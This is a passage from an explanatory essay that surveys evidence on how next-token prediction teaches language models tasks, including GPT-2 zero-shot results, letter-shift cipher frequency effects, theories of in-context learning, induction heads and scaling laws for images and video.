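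Millidge's argument applies most strongly to a predictor that has matched its corpus almost perfectly, and no real network has. Before that point, a network may generalise beyond its data, as children who have learned the past-tense rule say "goed" until they learn "went". Millidge accepts that this could happen and that further training might then remove the ability. He also leaves open whether a network could combine what many authors know into something none of them knew, though he finds current models surprisingly poor at this. Even if one could, a user might need to put so much information into the prompt that they had almost worked out the answer themselves.

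Millidge's conclusion depends on the training text, not on the loss. A model trained to predict the writings of a far more capable intelligence could give far more capable answers, but nobody has such writings. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem by rewarding correct answers, which makes them more probable even if nobody on the web would have written them. OpenAI's models resolved open mathematics problems after such training, so those results do not refute his claim about pretraining. Reinforcement learning works only to the extent that people or programs can judge the answers, which is much easier for a proof than for a solution to alignment.

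## How one objective covers many tasks

A network that represents the world and the people who write about it can predict text better. Premise 5 is the further claim that what the network learns can be useful on tasks nobody trained it for. This requires ordinary text to contain those tasks along with their answers, and training to give the answers enough weight for the network to learn them.

### Tasks inside ordinary text

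Writers often put a task next to its answer without meaning to teach anyone. A journalist quotes a French phrase and adds its English meaning, a help page lists questions with answers, and forum users end long posts with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a summary. A model that predicts the English words after the French phrase is translating, and one that predicts the words after "TL;DR" is summarising.

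*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, reports such passages throughout the model's training text. In one, the phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" comes just before its translation, "Patented without government warranty".

They also argued that a model with the lowest possible next-token loss has the lowest possible supervised loss too. Suppose a training sequence consists of the instruction "translate to French", an English sentence and its French translation. Supervised training can use the same loss per token as next-token prediction, but it adds up the loss over only the French tokens, while next-token prediction adds it up over all of them. A model whose probabilities match how often each token follows its context has the lowest possible average loss at every position, including the French ones.

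A perfect next-token predictor would also be optimal at every task written out in its training text. This does not show how well an imperfect predictor will do each task, because two networks with the same average loss can divide it differently, so that one is better at grammar and the other at translation. Radford and colleagues called their setting, in which the text spells out each task, slightly toy-like, since web pages rarely label their tasks. In preliminary experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

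A rare task also has little influence on the average loss. GPT-2's training text contained about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes, or one byte in 4,000. If French makes up the same share of tokens, lowering the loss on every French token by one nat lowers the average by 0.00025 nats.

For next-token prediction and a task to share a minimum, the training text must also continue the way the test expects. The LAMBADA test asks a model to supply the last word of a passage. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were reasonable continuations of the sentence but could not have ended it. Filtering out very common words, which seldom end a sentence, raised accuracy from 52.7% to 63.2%.

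### GPT-2 without task training

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, over ten times as many as GPT-1. OpenAI trained it on WebText, a collection of about 8 million web documents. GPT-1 needed further training for each task, but Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 without any, changing only the prompt. Researchers call this zero-shot evaluation.

| Task | Prompt | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
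| Questions about a document | Document, conversation so far, then "A:" | 55 | People: 89 |
| Summarising news | Article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | Three random sentences: 21.0; first three sentences: 31.6 |
| French to English | Pairs of translated sentences, then a French one | 11.5 | Best system trained without translated pairs: 33.5 |
| English to French | The same, with an English one | 5 | Word-by-word substitution: slightly higher |
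| General knowledge questions | Questions with answers, then a new question | 4.1% correct | Systems that search documents: 30% to 50% |

The first four scores measure how closely the output's wording matches human answers, on three different scales with a maximum of 100.

GPT-2 did best at reading comprehension, where it matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. It often relied on shortcuts, though, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. Its summaries were barely better than random sentences. But their score fell to 15.0 without "TL;DR:" in the prompt, so the cue did make the output more like a summary.

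The translation scores surprised the researchers because they had removed non-English pages from the training data. The 10 megabytes of French that remained were about 500 times less than earlier work on translation without paired sentences had typically used. GPT-2 translated better into English than into French, since its training had covered English thoroughly.

GPT-2's overall score on general knowledge questions was less impressive than its accuracy on the 1% of questions where it was most confident, which was 63.1%. Radford, who had considered himself good at trivia, answered 14 out of 100 questions correctly.

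The translation and general knowledge prompts contained worked examples, so researchers today would not call those tests zero-shot. The results are evidence that prediction begins to teach these tasks, though Radford and colleagues considered the performance far from usable. Scores generally improved with the logarithm of model size across four versions, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, argued that the tasks are "a subset of general language modeling", so performance on them should improve with more compute and data. GPT-3's results confirmed this a year later.

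### Had GPT-2 seen the tests?

The web text used to train a model may include the questions in a test, or even the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can make memorisation look like ability. Radford and colleagues checked for it by recording every sequence of eight words in WebText and looking for the same sequences in the tests.

On average, 3.2% of the sequences in six standard language modelling tests also appeared in WebText, compared with 5.9% in the tests' own training sets. WebText contained about 15% of the news documents in the reading comprehension test, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those. The researchers estimated that overlap added 0.5 to 1 point to the overall score of 55. WebText could not have contained the questions, because the test came out after the researchers stopped collecting links.

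On LAMBADA, removing every passage that overlapped at all with the training data lowered accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Contamination therefore explains little of GPT-2's performance on the tests the GPT-2 paper examined. However, the overlap check would miss a paraphrased question, and the paper recommends developing fuzzier matching. Contamination is harder to rule out for later models, whose training corpora are hundreds of times larger and often secret.

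### Millions of small exercises

GPT-2's tests covered a handful of tasks that researchers had already named. Wei's slides *Intuitions on language models*, from his time at OpenAI, describe pretraining as multi-task learning and illustrate this with many smaller tasks. Predicting the word after "The movie was" at the end of a film review teaches sentiment, because the word depends on whether the reviewer enjoyed the film. If a story puts one character in the kitchen and a second beside him, predicting which room the second then leaves takes some spatial reasoning.

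Many of the exercises are less useful. Wei follows a Wikipedia sentence about Joe Biden's first marriage one word at a time. Predicting his wife's name takes knowledge of the world, but the next tokens are a comma, "a" and "student", and Wei suggests that "student" may be impossible to predict. Next-token prediction gives each of these tokens equal weight, regardless of how useful the skill behind it is.

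Wei writes overall accuracy as a weighted sum of the accuracies on all these tasks. In his illustration, grammar has a weight of one in a thousand and sentiment analysis one in a million. A small network would therefore gain more by using its few parameters for grammar. Wei guesses that a larger network also has room for rare facts and complicated rules, which would explain why some abilities appear only at larger scale.

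His data show that larger models did not do better on every task, even though their average loss was lower. Across 202 tasks in the BIG-Bench collection, accuracy rose smoothly with model size on 29% and abruptly on 33%. It stayed flat on 22%, had no clear relation to size on 13%, and fell with size on 2.5%. These figures predate current models, which may do better on some of the flat tasks.

### How skills could combine

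If a model needed examples of every task, even a huge corpus would cover too few tasks. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical account of how a model could combine skills that never occurred together in its training text.

Arora and Goyal imagine that every passage requires several skills, drawn at random from a large set. For example, understanding "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" requires working out whom "they" refers to and knowing something about councils, permits and demonstrations. A reader is certain that the councilmen feared violence, so a model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit on the question of who feared violence, all of it avoidable. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's loss on such comprehension questions closely tracks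 its avoidable loss on ordinary text.

They then assume the scaling laws hold, so training ten times as many weights on ten times as much text roughly halves the avoidable loss. Suppose this cuts the share of passages on which the model makes a serious mistake from 10% to 5%, and that each passage needs eight skills. The argument then has three steps.

1. When the smaller model makes mistakes on 10% of passages, those mistakes cannot be concentrated on too many skills, because each skill appears in a random selection of passages. By the paper's basic theorem, at least 80% of skills must have an error rate of about 31% or less.
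2. Join the passages into random pairs. The larger model makes a mistake on 5% of single passages, so at most 10% of the pairs contain one.
3. Each pair of passages uses sixteen random skills, which form eight random pairs of skills. The numbers are now the same as in step 1, with pairs of skills in place of single skills, so the same guarantee holds for at least 80% of pairs of skills.

Another round of scaling extends the guarantee to sets of four skills. With 10,000 skills there are over 400 trillion such sets, far more than the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. A model that can handle a large share of these sets must be combining skills in ways that did not appear in its training data.

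Each round takes a hundred times the compute, because it uses ten times the weights and ten times the text. The theory also assumes much of what makes the result possible, in particular that skills occur together at random and that falling loss reflects better comprehension. It does not explain how a network combines skills. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that it cannot predict how fast the loss will fall within a specialised body of text, such as mathematics, as the average loss over all text falls. The theory therefore offers the least assurance about rare tasks.

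### Thirteen letters or twelve

A letter-shift cipher replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 13, "ship" becomes "fuvc", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "etub". A person decodes either by counting back the same number of places, so anyone who can decode one can decode the other. But people on internet forums use the 13-letter shift to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, which makes it over 100 times more common in web text than the 12-letter shift.

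In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same sentence in two ciphers, one shifting each letter by 13 places and the other by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded the 13-place version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." For the 12-place version, it produced a fluent but unrelated sentence, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

They then tested all 25 possible shifts on 100 sentences, telling the model the shift and giving it an example each time. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. These are the three most common shifts in C4, a public web corpus. GPT-4 scored below 3% on each of the other 22, including a shift of 2. Other pairs of tasks gave similar results.

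| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Forming an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Applying a formula to a number | 9/5 × number + 32: 33% | 7/5 × number + 31: 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetically: 80% | In reverse: 32% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% when sorting numbers in those orders. This makes it less likely that reversing an order is harder in itself.

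GPT-4's decoding accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this using Bayes' rule. When a model is uncertain which letters the cipher stands for, it tends to output the candidate answer that is more probable as English. This tendency helps it predict web text but makes it less accurate at decoding unusual messages.

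Performance does not follow frequency exactly, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, the most common shift. McCoy and colleagues counted tasks in public corpora, which may differ from OpenAI's training text, and they used simple prompts. They claim that rare tasks are harder for language models, not impossible.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) takes up the same question for models trained on images with captions. It compares how often a concept occurs in four training sets with how well models handle it in tests they were not trained for, and concludes that good performance needs exponentially more data. If that held for text, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a task would improve performance only as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Scaling would still help with rare tasks, because a larger corpus contains more examples of each, but the gains would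 be slow. The evidence concerns a different kind of model and training objective, so it supports the objection only by analogy.

### Rare tasks in reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 did nearly as well on the rare versions of five tasks as on the common ones. When forming acronyms, it scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second.

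The gap returned on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list better alphabetically than in reverse. When the answers were improbable, it decoded the 13-letter shift better than the 12-letter one. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It got almost all of the second-letter acronyms right but used far more reasoning tokens on them. Frequency had become less important to accuracy but still affected how much reasoning the model needed.

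*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) later tested more models on all 25 shifts, using single seven-letter words and a prompt to reason step by step. Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44%, GPT-4o 80% and OpenAI's o3-mini 98%. These results are much better than GPT-4's near-total failure on most shifts, but the words were short and relatively probable, the conditions that suited o1 best. o3-mini dates from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since.

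These gains do not all come from next-token prediction, because o1 and o3-mini had extra training in reasoning. Still, a model can have a skill that a simple prompt fails to bring out. When Chen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B write its own instructions after seeing three sample questions, its score rose from 44% to 61%. Across the largest models, such instructions helped more with rare shifts than with common ones, possibly because they covered what to do at the end of the alphabet. However, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 77% to 67%.

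## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

No corpus covers every task someone might want done, and McCoy and colleagues found that language models do worse on rare tasks. Premise 5 would be stronger if a model could learn a new task during use. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that GPT-3 could do this to some extent. The user writes an instruction, some worked examples or both, and the model completes the next case by predicting how the text continues. Its weights don't change.

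Brown and colleagues called learning a task from examples in the prompt "in-context learning". They left open whether the model learns the task from scratch or recognises a task it saw in training, and researchers still disagree. Their definition would apply to any architecture, but *Nested Learning* (2025) notes that researchers later narrowed it to transformers trained on next-token prediction.

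### What examples added to GPT-3

OpenAI trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, each on the same amount of text. The researchers tested them with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with an instruction and one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in the 2,048-token prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). These are some of the largest model's scores.

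| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| Removing random characters inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

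The translation scores are out of 100, as they were for GPT-2. "Many" means 64 examples for translation and 100 for the two word puzzles.

One Romanian-English sentence pair in the prompt nearly doubled GPT-3's score for translating Romanian into English, and 63 more pairs added almost nothing. One pair is too little to learn a language from, so it must have prompted the model to use Romanian it had learned in training. Translation into Romanian stayed poor regardless of the number of examples, probably because 93% of the training text was English. The word puzzles are better evidence of learning from the prompt. They are so artificial that they probably never appeared in the training text, and the model could hardly do them from an instruction alone.

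Examples also helped on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-2 had lost points on it by choosing words that continued the sentence instead of ending it. With completed examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, but the smallest version of GPT-3 did almost 20 points worse with the same examples. Across most tasks, larger models gained more from examples.

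Given a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The 13-billion-weight version got two-digit sums right only half the time. To check for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found 17. GPT-3 often made mistakes by failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

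### How predicting coin flips produces a learner

A coin-flip example helps explain why training on next-token prediction can teach a network to learn from its prompt. Suppose each training sequence records flips of a new coin, whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The network can't rely on coin biases stored in its weights, because it has to predict flips of coins that weren't in its training data. Its only evidence about a new coin's bias is the flips so far in the sequence.

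The best prediction comes from averaging over all possible coins. The probability of one particular sequence with h heads and t tails is h! × t! / (h + t + 1)!. For three heads and a tail in a given order, this is 1/20. For the same four flips with another head after them, it is 1/30. Heads therefore follow those four flips two times in three. The general rule, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century, is

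probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 3 heads in 4 flips, the rule gives a 4/6 probability of heads on the next flip. A network that ignored the earlier flips would have a loss of 1 bit per flip, while one that followed the rule would approach 0.72 bits on long sequences. Training therefore pushes the network towards the rule. Its fixed weights then contain a procedure for estimating a coin's bias from its flips, which works on coins not seen in training. The rule averages over the coin's possible biases, and Solomonoff induction does the same kind of averaging over all programs.

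Real transformers can learn this. In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) trained a small three-layer transformer on sequences generated by essentially the same rule. They then tested it on eight other sources of random bits, some with a bias that drifted over time. On each one, it did about as well as the best single guess repeated throughout, or better.

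### From coins to documents

Web text has hidden causes too. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assume that each document has a hidden concept that determines what tends to follow what. In a short Wikipedia biography, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then an occupation. To predict such a page well, a model has to infer from the first sentences what kind of page it is.

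When a prompt said Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ended with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability. Xie and colleagues treat each example as evidence about which concept the prompt follows, just as each sentence in the account of the storm was evidence about whether the captain or a passenger was writing. If each example is three times as likely under "name, then nationality" as under a rival concept, five examples multiply the odds in favor of "name, then nationality" by 243.

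A prompt made of examples does not look like a real document. Biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and the jump may look like evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, the model still reaches the best possible answer if the right concept is among those the training documents used and each example's evidence for it outweighs the distortion from the jumps.

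Experiments on a small artificial corpus tested this account. Both transformers and LSTMs learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. Larger networks learned better from the examples than smaller ones even when their pretraining loss was the same, which the theory does not explain.

Shivam Garg and colleagues (2022) tested a harder kind of task, in which the answer is a number. Each training sequence paired lists of 20 numbers with outputs, and each output was a weighted sum of the numbers in its list. The 20 weights were random and changed with every sequence. After training, the transformer predicted outputs for new sums about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method and the best possible one here. Garg and colleagues trained the network to predict only the outputs and gave it numbers instead of text. Their result shows what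 a transformer can learn when trained entirely on such problems, which is very different from training on web text.

### Induction heads

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found a mechanism that could account for some of language models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Two attention heads (a head is one of several attention calculations in a layer) together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story introduces a Mrs Quillfeather, whose name the tokenizer splits into "Quill" and "feather". When "Quill" appears again, the two heads make the model more likely to predict "feather".

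1. In an early layer, a head at each position looks at the previous token and adds information about it to the current position's vector. The vector for "feather" now records that "Quill" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the second head, called the induction head, starts from the new "Quill" and looks for earlier positions that record "Quill" as the token before them. It finds "feather".
3. The induction head copies "feather" forward, which raises its score as the next token.

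The heads respond to the repetition rather than the word, so the name could be one that appeared in no training document. The same operation would be useful in a prompt of examples if the matching were looser, so that a new case could match a similar earlier one.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much better models predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) suggests that the change was abrupt because one head has to record the previous token and another has to search for that record, and neither step lowers the loss without the other.

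In small models without the networks that normally follow attention, removing the induction heads greatly reduced how much the models' predictions improved between the 50th and 500th tokens. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that induction heads formed at the same point in training as this improvement appeared. Improvement over a long passage is also a broader measure than learning a task from examples.

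Copying can't be the only way transformers learn from examples in the prompt. Transformers in Todd et al. (2026), *In-Context Algebra*, learned to solve algebra problems in which the symbols had no fixed meaning. One attention head copied the answer from an example with the same two symbols in reverse order. But the networks also learned to recognise the identity element (the symbol that leaves others unchanged, as zero does in addition) and to rule out answers that the group's structure did not allow.

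### When the ability appears, and when it fades

Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) studied which properties of training data lead to in-context learning. They trained networks on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. A network could predict the last character's label either by memorising every character's label during training or by finding the same character earlier in the sequence and copying its label.

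Networks learned to use the sequence when characters came in bursts, so that one that had just appeared was likely to appear again. Having many rare characters, and characters whose labels could vary, also helped. Natural text has all these properties. The name of a minor figure in a novel may occur thirty times there and nowhere else, so looking back at earlier pages helps far more than memorising the name. Networks that relied more on the sequence usually memorised less. They did both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in a language.

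In Chan and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned from context but recurrent networks of similar size did not. Xie and colleagues' LSTMs did learn from context, so how much the architecture matters seems to depend on the data. This is relevant to premise 1 because a general method should not depend heavily on one network design.

Aaditya Singh and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on the same kind of data for much longer. In-context learning appeared and then faded because the networks began relying on memorised labels, even as the loss kept falling. Penalising large weights helped preserve this ability. Web text is harder to memorise because it constantly introduces new names and subjects, and language models have kept the ability through very long training runs. But Singh and colleagues' result, and Xie and colleagues' finding that networks with equal loss can differ in this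 ability, show that pretraining loss is an unreliable guide to how well a network learns from its prompt.

### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) gave models examples with random labels, so that a glowing film review might be marked "negative". This barely reduced accuracy on new cases. The models seemed to get the available labels and the answer format from the examples, while relying on what they had already learned about sentiment. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assumed that pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks. Their theory also led them to conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

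How well a model learns from the labels in its prompt depends partly on its size. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" and "bar", and found that large enough models still worked out which word went with which kind of input. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that models use the labels and can learn completely new tasks. But associations from pretraining continued to influence the answers no matter how many examples contradicted them. Labels closer to the question also counted for more, whereas an ordinary statistical method would give all examples the same weight.

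The coins show why a limited range of training tasks can produce a recogniser. Suppose every coin in training had a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. The best predictor would only have to decide which kind it was seeing. If a fair coin came up heads 54 times in 100 flips, this predictor would be almost certain that it was an 80% coin, and would give heads a probability of 0.80. More flips would not help, because the predictor cannot represent a fair coin.

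*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the same point about linear regression with a fixed set of training tasks. The best solution to the training objective is to treat every new prompt as one of those tasks or a mixture of them. A network that learns an unseen task therefore either fell short of the best solution or was trained on so many tasks that a general procedure was easier to find. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) uses the term "true" in-context learning only for success on tasks outside the training set. It adds that experiments often contradict each other because they are so sensitive to their settings.

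Results with real prompts are just as unstable. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that performance can range from almost random to as good as the best systems, depending on the examples in the prompt.

### Is it Bayesian, and is it learning?

If in-context learning were Bayesian, as Xie and colleagues suggest, a model's current forecast would have to equal the average of its possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by the probability it assigns to each observation. Laplace's rule meets this requirement. After 3 heads in 4 flips, it gives heads a probability of 4/6. That probability rises to 5/7 if the next flip is heads and falls to 4/7 if it is tails. The weighted average is (4/6 × 5/7) + (2/6 × 4/7) = 4/6.

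Fabian Falck and colleagues (2024) tested language models for this property on data whose order did not matter, such as coin flips. The models violated it, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would, so Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This is good evidence against treating a language model's forecasts from data in its prompt as proper statistical inference, but weaker evidence against Xie and colleagues' explanation of where in-context learning comes from. People invent some of the lists of coin flips on the web and tend to alternate too much between heads and tails, and a model that predicts web text has to allow for this.

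de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, defined learning as keeping errors low on new cases from any source, including sources unlike the examples. He tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples and about 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks used strings of symbols, mazes and vending machines, with as little natural language as possible, so that the models had to work from the examples. He also made 5% of the labels wrong, so a model that had learned the true rule would score 95%.

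With their best prompt, the models averaged 94% at spotting "abcabb" inside a longer string. They did much worse on other tasks with closely related structure, scoring 63% at checking a path through a maze, for example. The best averages usually needed 50 to 100 examples, many more than the term "few-shot" suggests. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started very low but almost matched the accuracy with real instructions once there were enough examples. Shuffling the examples made little difference. Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, especially with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

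He concludes that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning but is a weak form of it. His definition is stricter than the usual one, which requires success only on new cases from the same source as the examples. Traditional methods such as nearest neighbours beat the models' average on about half the tasks where he tried them, but those methods trained on 2,000 examples, while the models saw at most 100. He left out models trained to reason before answering, which he expects to do better but still have difficulty with complex tasks.

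Niu et al. (2025) find in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training corpus but does not amount to running an independent symbolic algorithm.

### Playing against an opponent

People and markets, unlike coins, react to predictions. Mohri and colleagues studied a model that acts on its predictions against an opponent trying to make it fail. They measured its regret, which is how much better it would have done per round by always repeating the single action that turned out best. A good learner's regret shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

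Laplace's rule has this property if the player adds a little randomness to its choices. A model that is accurate on its training data may lack it. If the training bits were independent and a third of them were 1s, the best predictor always gives 1 a probability of one third. A player who relies on it will nearly always guess 0, and will lose almost every round to an opponent who plays only 1s.

Mohri and colleagues prove that any next-token predictor can avoid this with almost no loss of accuracy. The modified predictor behaves like the original until its regret is too high for the sequence to be a plausible sample of its training data, and then switches to the counting rule. The switch almost never happens on ordinary data, so a network won't learn to make it from ordinary data. They therefore added to the training data selected sequences on which the original transformer did badly. The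 new transformer learned to handle all eight test sources and remained about as good on the original data.

The proof assumes that the predictor has access to the whole game. If it has access to only a fixed number of recent moves, some predictors cannot be made safe against every opponent while staying close to the original and keeping the same window. A longer window solves this. For premise 5, the result means that next-token prediction is compatible with learning in unfamiliar conditions but does not guarantee it.

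### Hundreds of examples

GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens limited how much it could learn from a prompt. In 2024 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read a million tokens, to test prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples. Performance improved on a wide range of tasks. When they swapped the labels on a sentiment test to contradict their usual meanings, the model did badly with few examples but came close to its normal accuracy with many. This conflicts with the finding that examples cannot overcome associations from pretraining, though that study used earlier models. Agarwal and colleagues also found that next-token loss did not reliably show how well a model would do with more examples.

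Google reported that Gemini 1.5, after reading a grammar, a word list and some translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, translated it about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of the grammar book came from its translated example sentences, and little from its explanations. This suggests that the model learned more from examples than from instruction, as might be expected from training on next-token prediction.

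Small models still gain little from extra examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on arithmetic with altered rules, which they must infer from up to 512 examples. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights scored 19.0% with no examples and 34.7% with 64, while the 1.5-billion-weight version rose only from 17.4% to 19.4%. The 7-billion-weight version with extra training in mathematics peaked at 25.3% with eight examples and then fell to 20.4%. Extra training on ordinary mathematics may have made it harder for the model to learn new rules.

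### Surprise without a change of weights

Sutton told Patel that a language model does not change after a surprise, and Patel replied that it does adjust within the context.

The coin predictor supports Patel on the narrow point. It assigns heads a probability of 4/6, and if the coin lands tails, it lowers the probability to 4/7 for the next flip. This is exactly the update that the evidence justifies, and it happens without changing any weights.

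Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning without training* that changing the context is more like changing the weights than it looks. In a transformer, attention changes a token's vector according to the context, and a small network then multiplies the result by its weights. Suppose a weight of 2 multiplies the number 3, giving 6. If the context changes the 3 to a 4, the output is 8. A weight of about 2.67 would have given the same output from the original 3, so the context has had the effect of a temporary weight update. This equivalence holds for any change the context makes, so it does not show that the update is useful.

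Sutton's objection is stronger on whether the learning lasts. Patel summarizes Sutton's position as the claim that language models cannot learn on the job, however large they become. An assistant that picks up a firm's procedures during a long conversation will start the next one without them, unless someone puts them in the prompt again or a developer trains them into the weights.

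## The same method on images, proteins, games and other sequences

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from text, or from games and routes written out like text. If next-token prediction is a general method in Sutton's sense, it should also work where knowledge of language is useless, as with photographs, genomes or the movements of a robot arm. Researchers have tried it on all of these, and in each case they first had to turn the data into a sequence of tokens.

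### Turning an image into tokens

The simplest way to tokenise an image is to make each colour value a token. A 32 × 32 pixel image has three values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, so it becomes 3,072 tokens. A 512 × 512 pixel image would become 786,432 tokens, which is too many for most purposes.

Developers therefore often use a learned codebook, a list of vectors that stand for typical patches of an image. An encoder network turns each patch into a vector, and a program replaces that vector with the nearest one in the codebook. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for brightness and one for how much brighter the right side is than the left. The encoder turns one patch into (0.8, 0.1), and the codebook has four entries.

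| Code | Vector | Rough meaning | Squared distance from the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 0.0) | Dark | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.0) | Bright | 0.02 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.8) | Dark left, bright right | 0.58 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.8) | Bright left, dark right | 0.90 |

An image patch encoded as (0.8, 0.1) becomes token 1, which the decoder network receives as (0.9, 0.0), so some detail is permanently lost. Reading the tokens row by row gives a sequence, and a transformer learns to predict the next token as it would the next word. To make a new picture, the transformer generates tokens and the decoder turns them into pixels.

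Developers train the encoder, codebook and decoder together to reproduce images, so they don't write the codebook's entries by hand. But they do choose the patch size, the number of entries and what counts as a good reproduction. Text also needs a tokenizer, but unlike the image tokenizer, it loses no information.

### The same curve for images, video and mathematics

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on web photographs, short videos, images with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. Several of them had measured the scaling laws for text earlier that year. They fed in some images as colour values and others through a codebook that turned 64 × 64 pixels into 256 tokens. In every domain the loss followed the same form:

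L = E + (C₀/C)^c

C is the compute and E is the fitted floor on the loss, as in the Chinchilla formula. C₀ is a constant, and c sets how quickly the loss above that floor shrinks as compute grows. The last column below follows from c.

| Data | c | Floor E (nats per token) | Loss above the floor removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 3.13 | 35% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 2.21 | 21% |
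| Images, 64 × 64 pixels as 256 codes | 0.11 | 4.09 | 22% |
| Video, 16 frames of 256 codes | 0.14 | 0.95 | 28% |
| Images predicted from captions | 0.15 | 1.93 | 29% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 0.14 | 32% |

These gains are similar to the one-third that the refitted Chinchilla formula gives for text. The exponent of only 0.048 from GPT-3's losses is not comparable, because Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a floor for text and fitted the whole loss.

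Curves of the same form can imply very different amounts of compute. On 8 × 8 images, networks with about a billion weights came within a few nats of the minimum loss of 602 nats per image. By the fitted formula, coming within one nat of the minimum would take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for these images and about 2 × 10⁴⁶ for 32 × 32 images. The latter is more than 10²⁰ times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. An extrapolation that long is only an illustration, and Henighan and colleagues do not expect practical tasks to need a perfect model.

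Better prediction also helped the networks learn a new task. Henighan and colleagues gave their 32 × 32 image networks a new output layer and trained them further to classify photographs. Classification kept improving with network size, even at sizes where the prediction loss had almost stopped falling. This agrees with Branwen's view that the last small gains in prediction matter most. But in mathematics, on problems harder than any in the training data, larger networks did better only to the extent that they also did better on problems like those in the training data.

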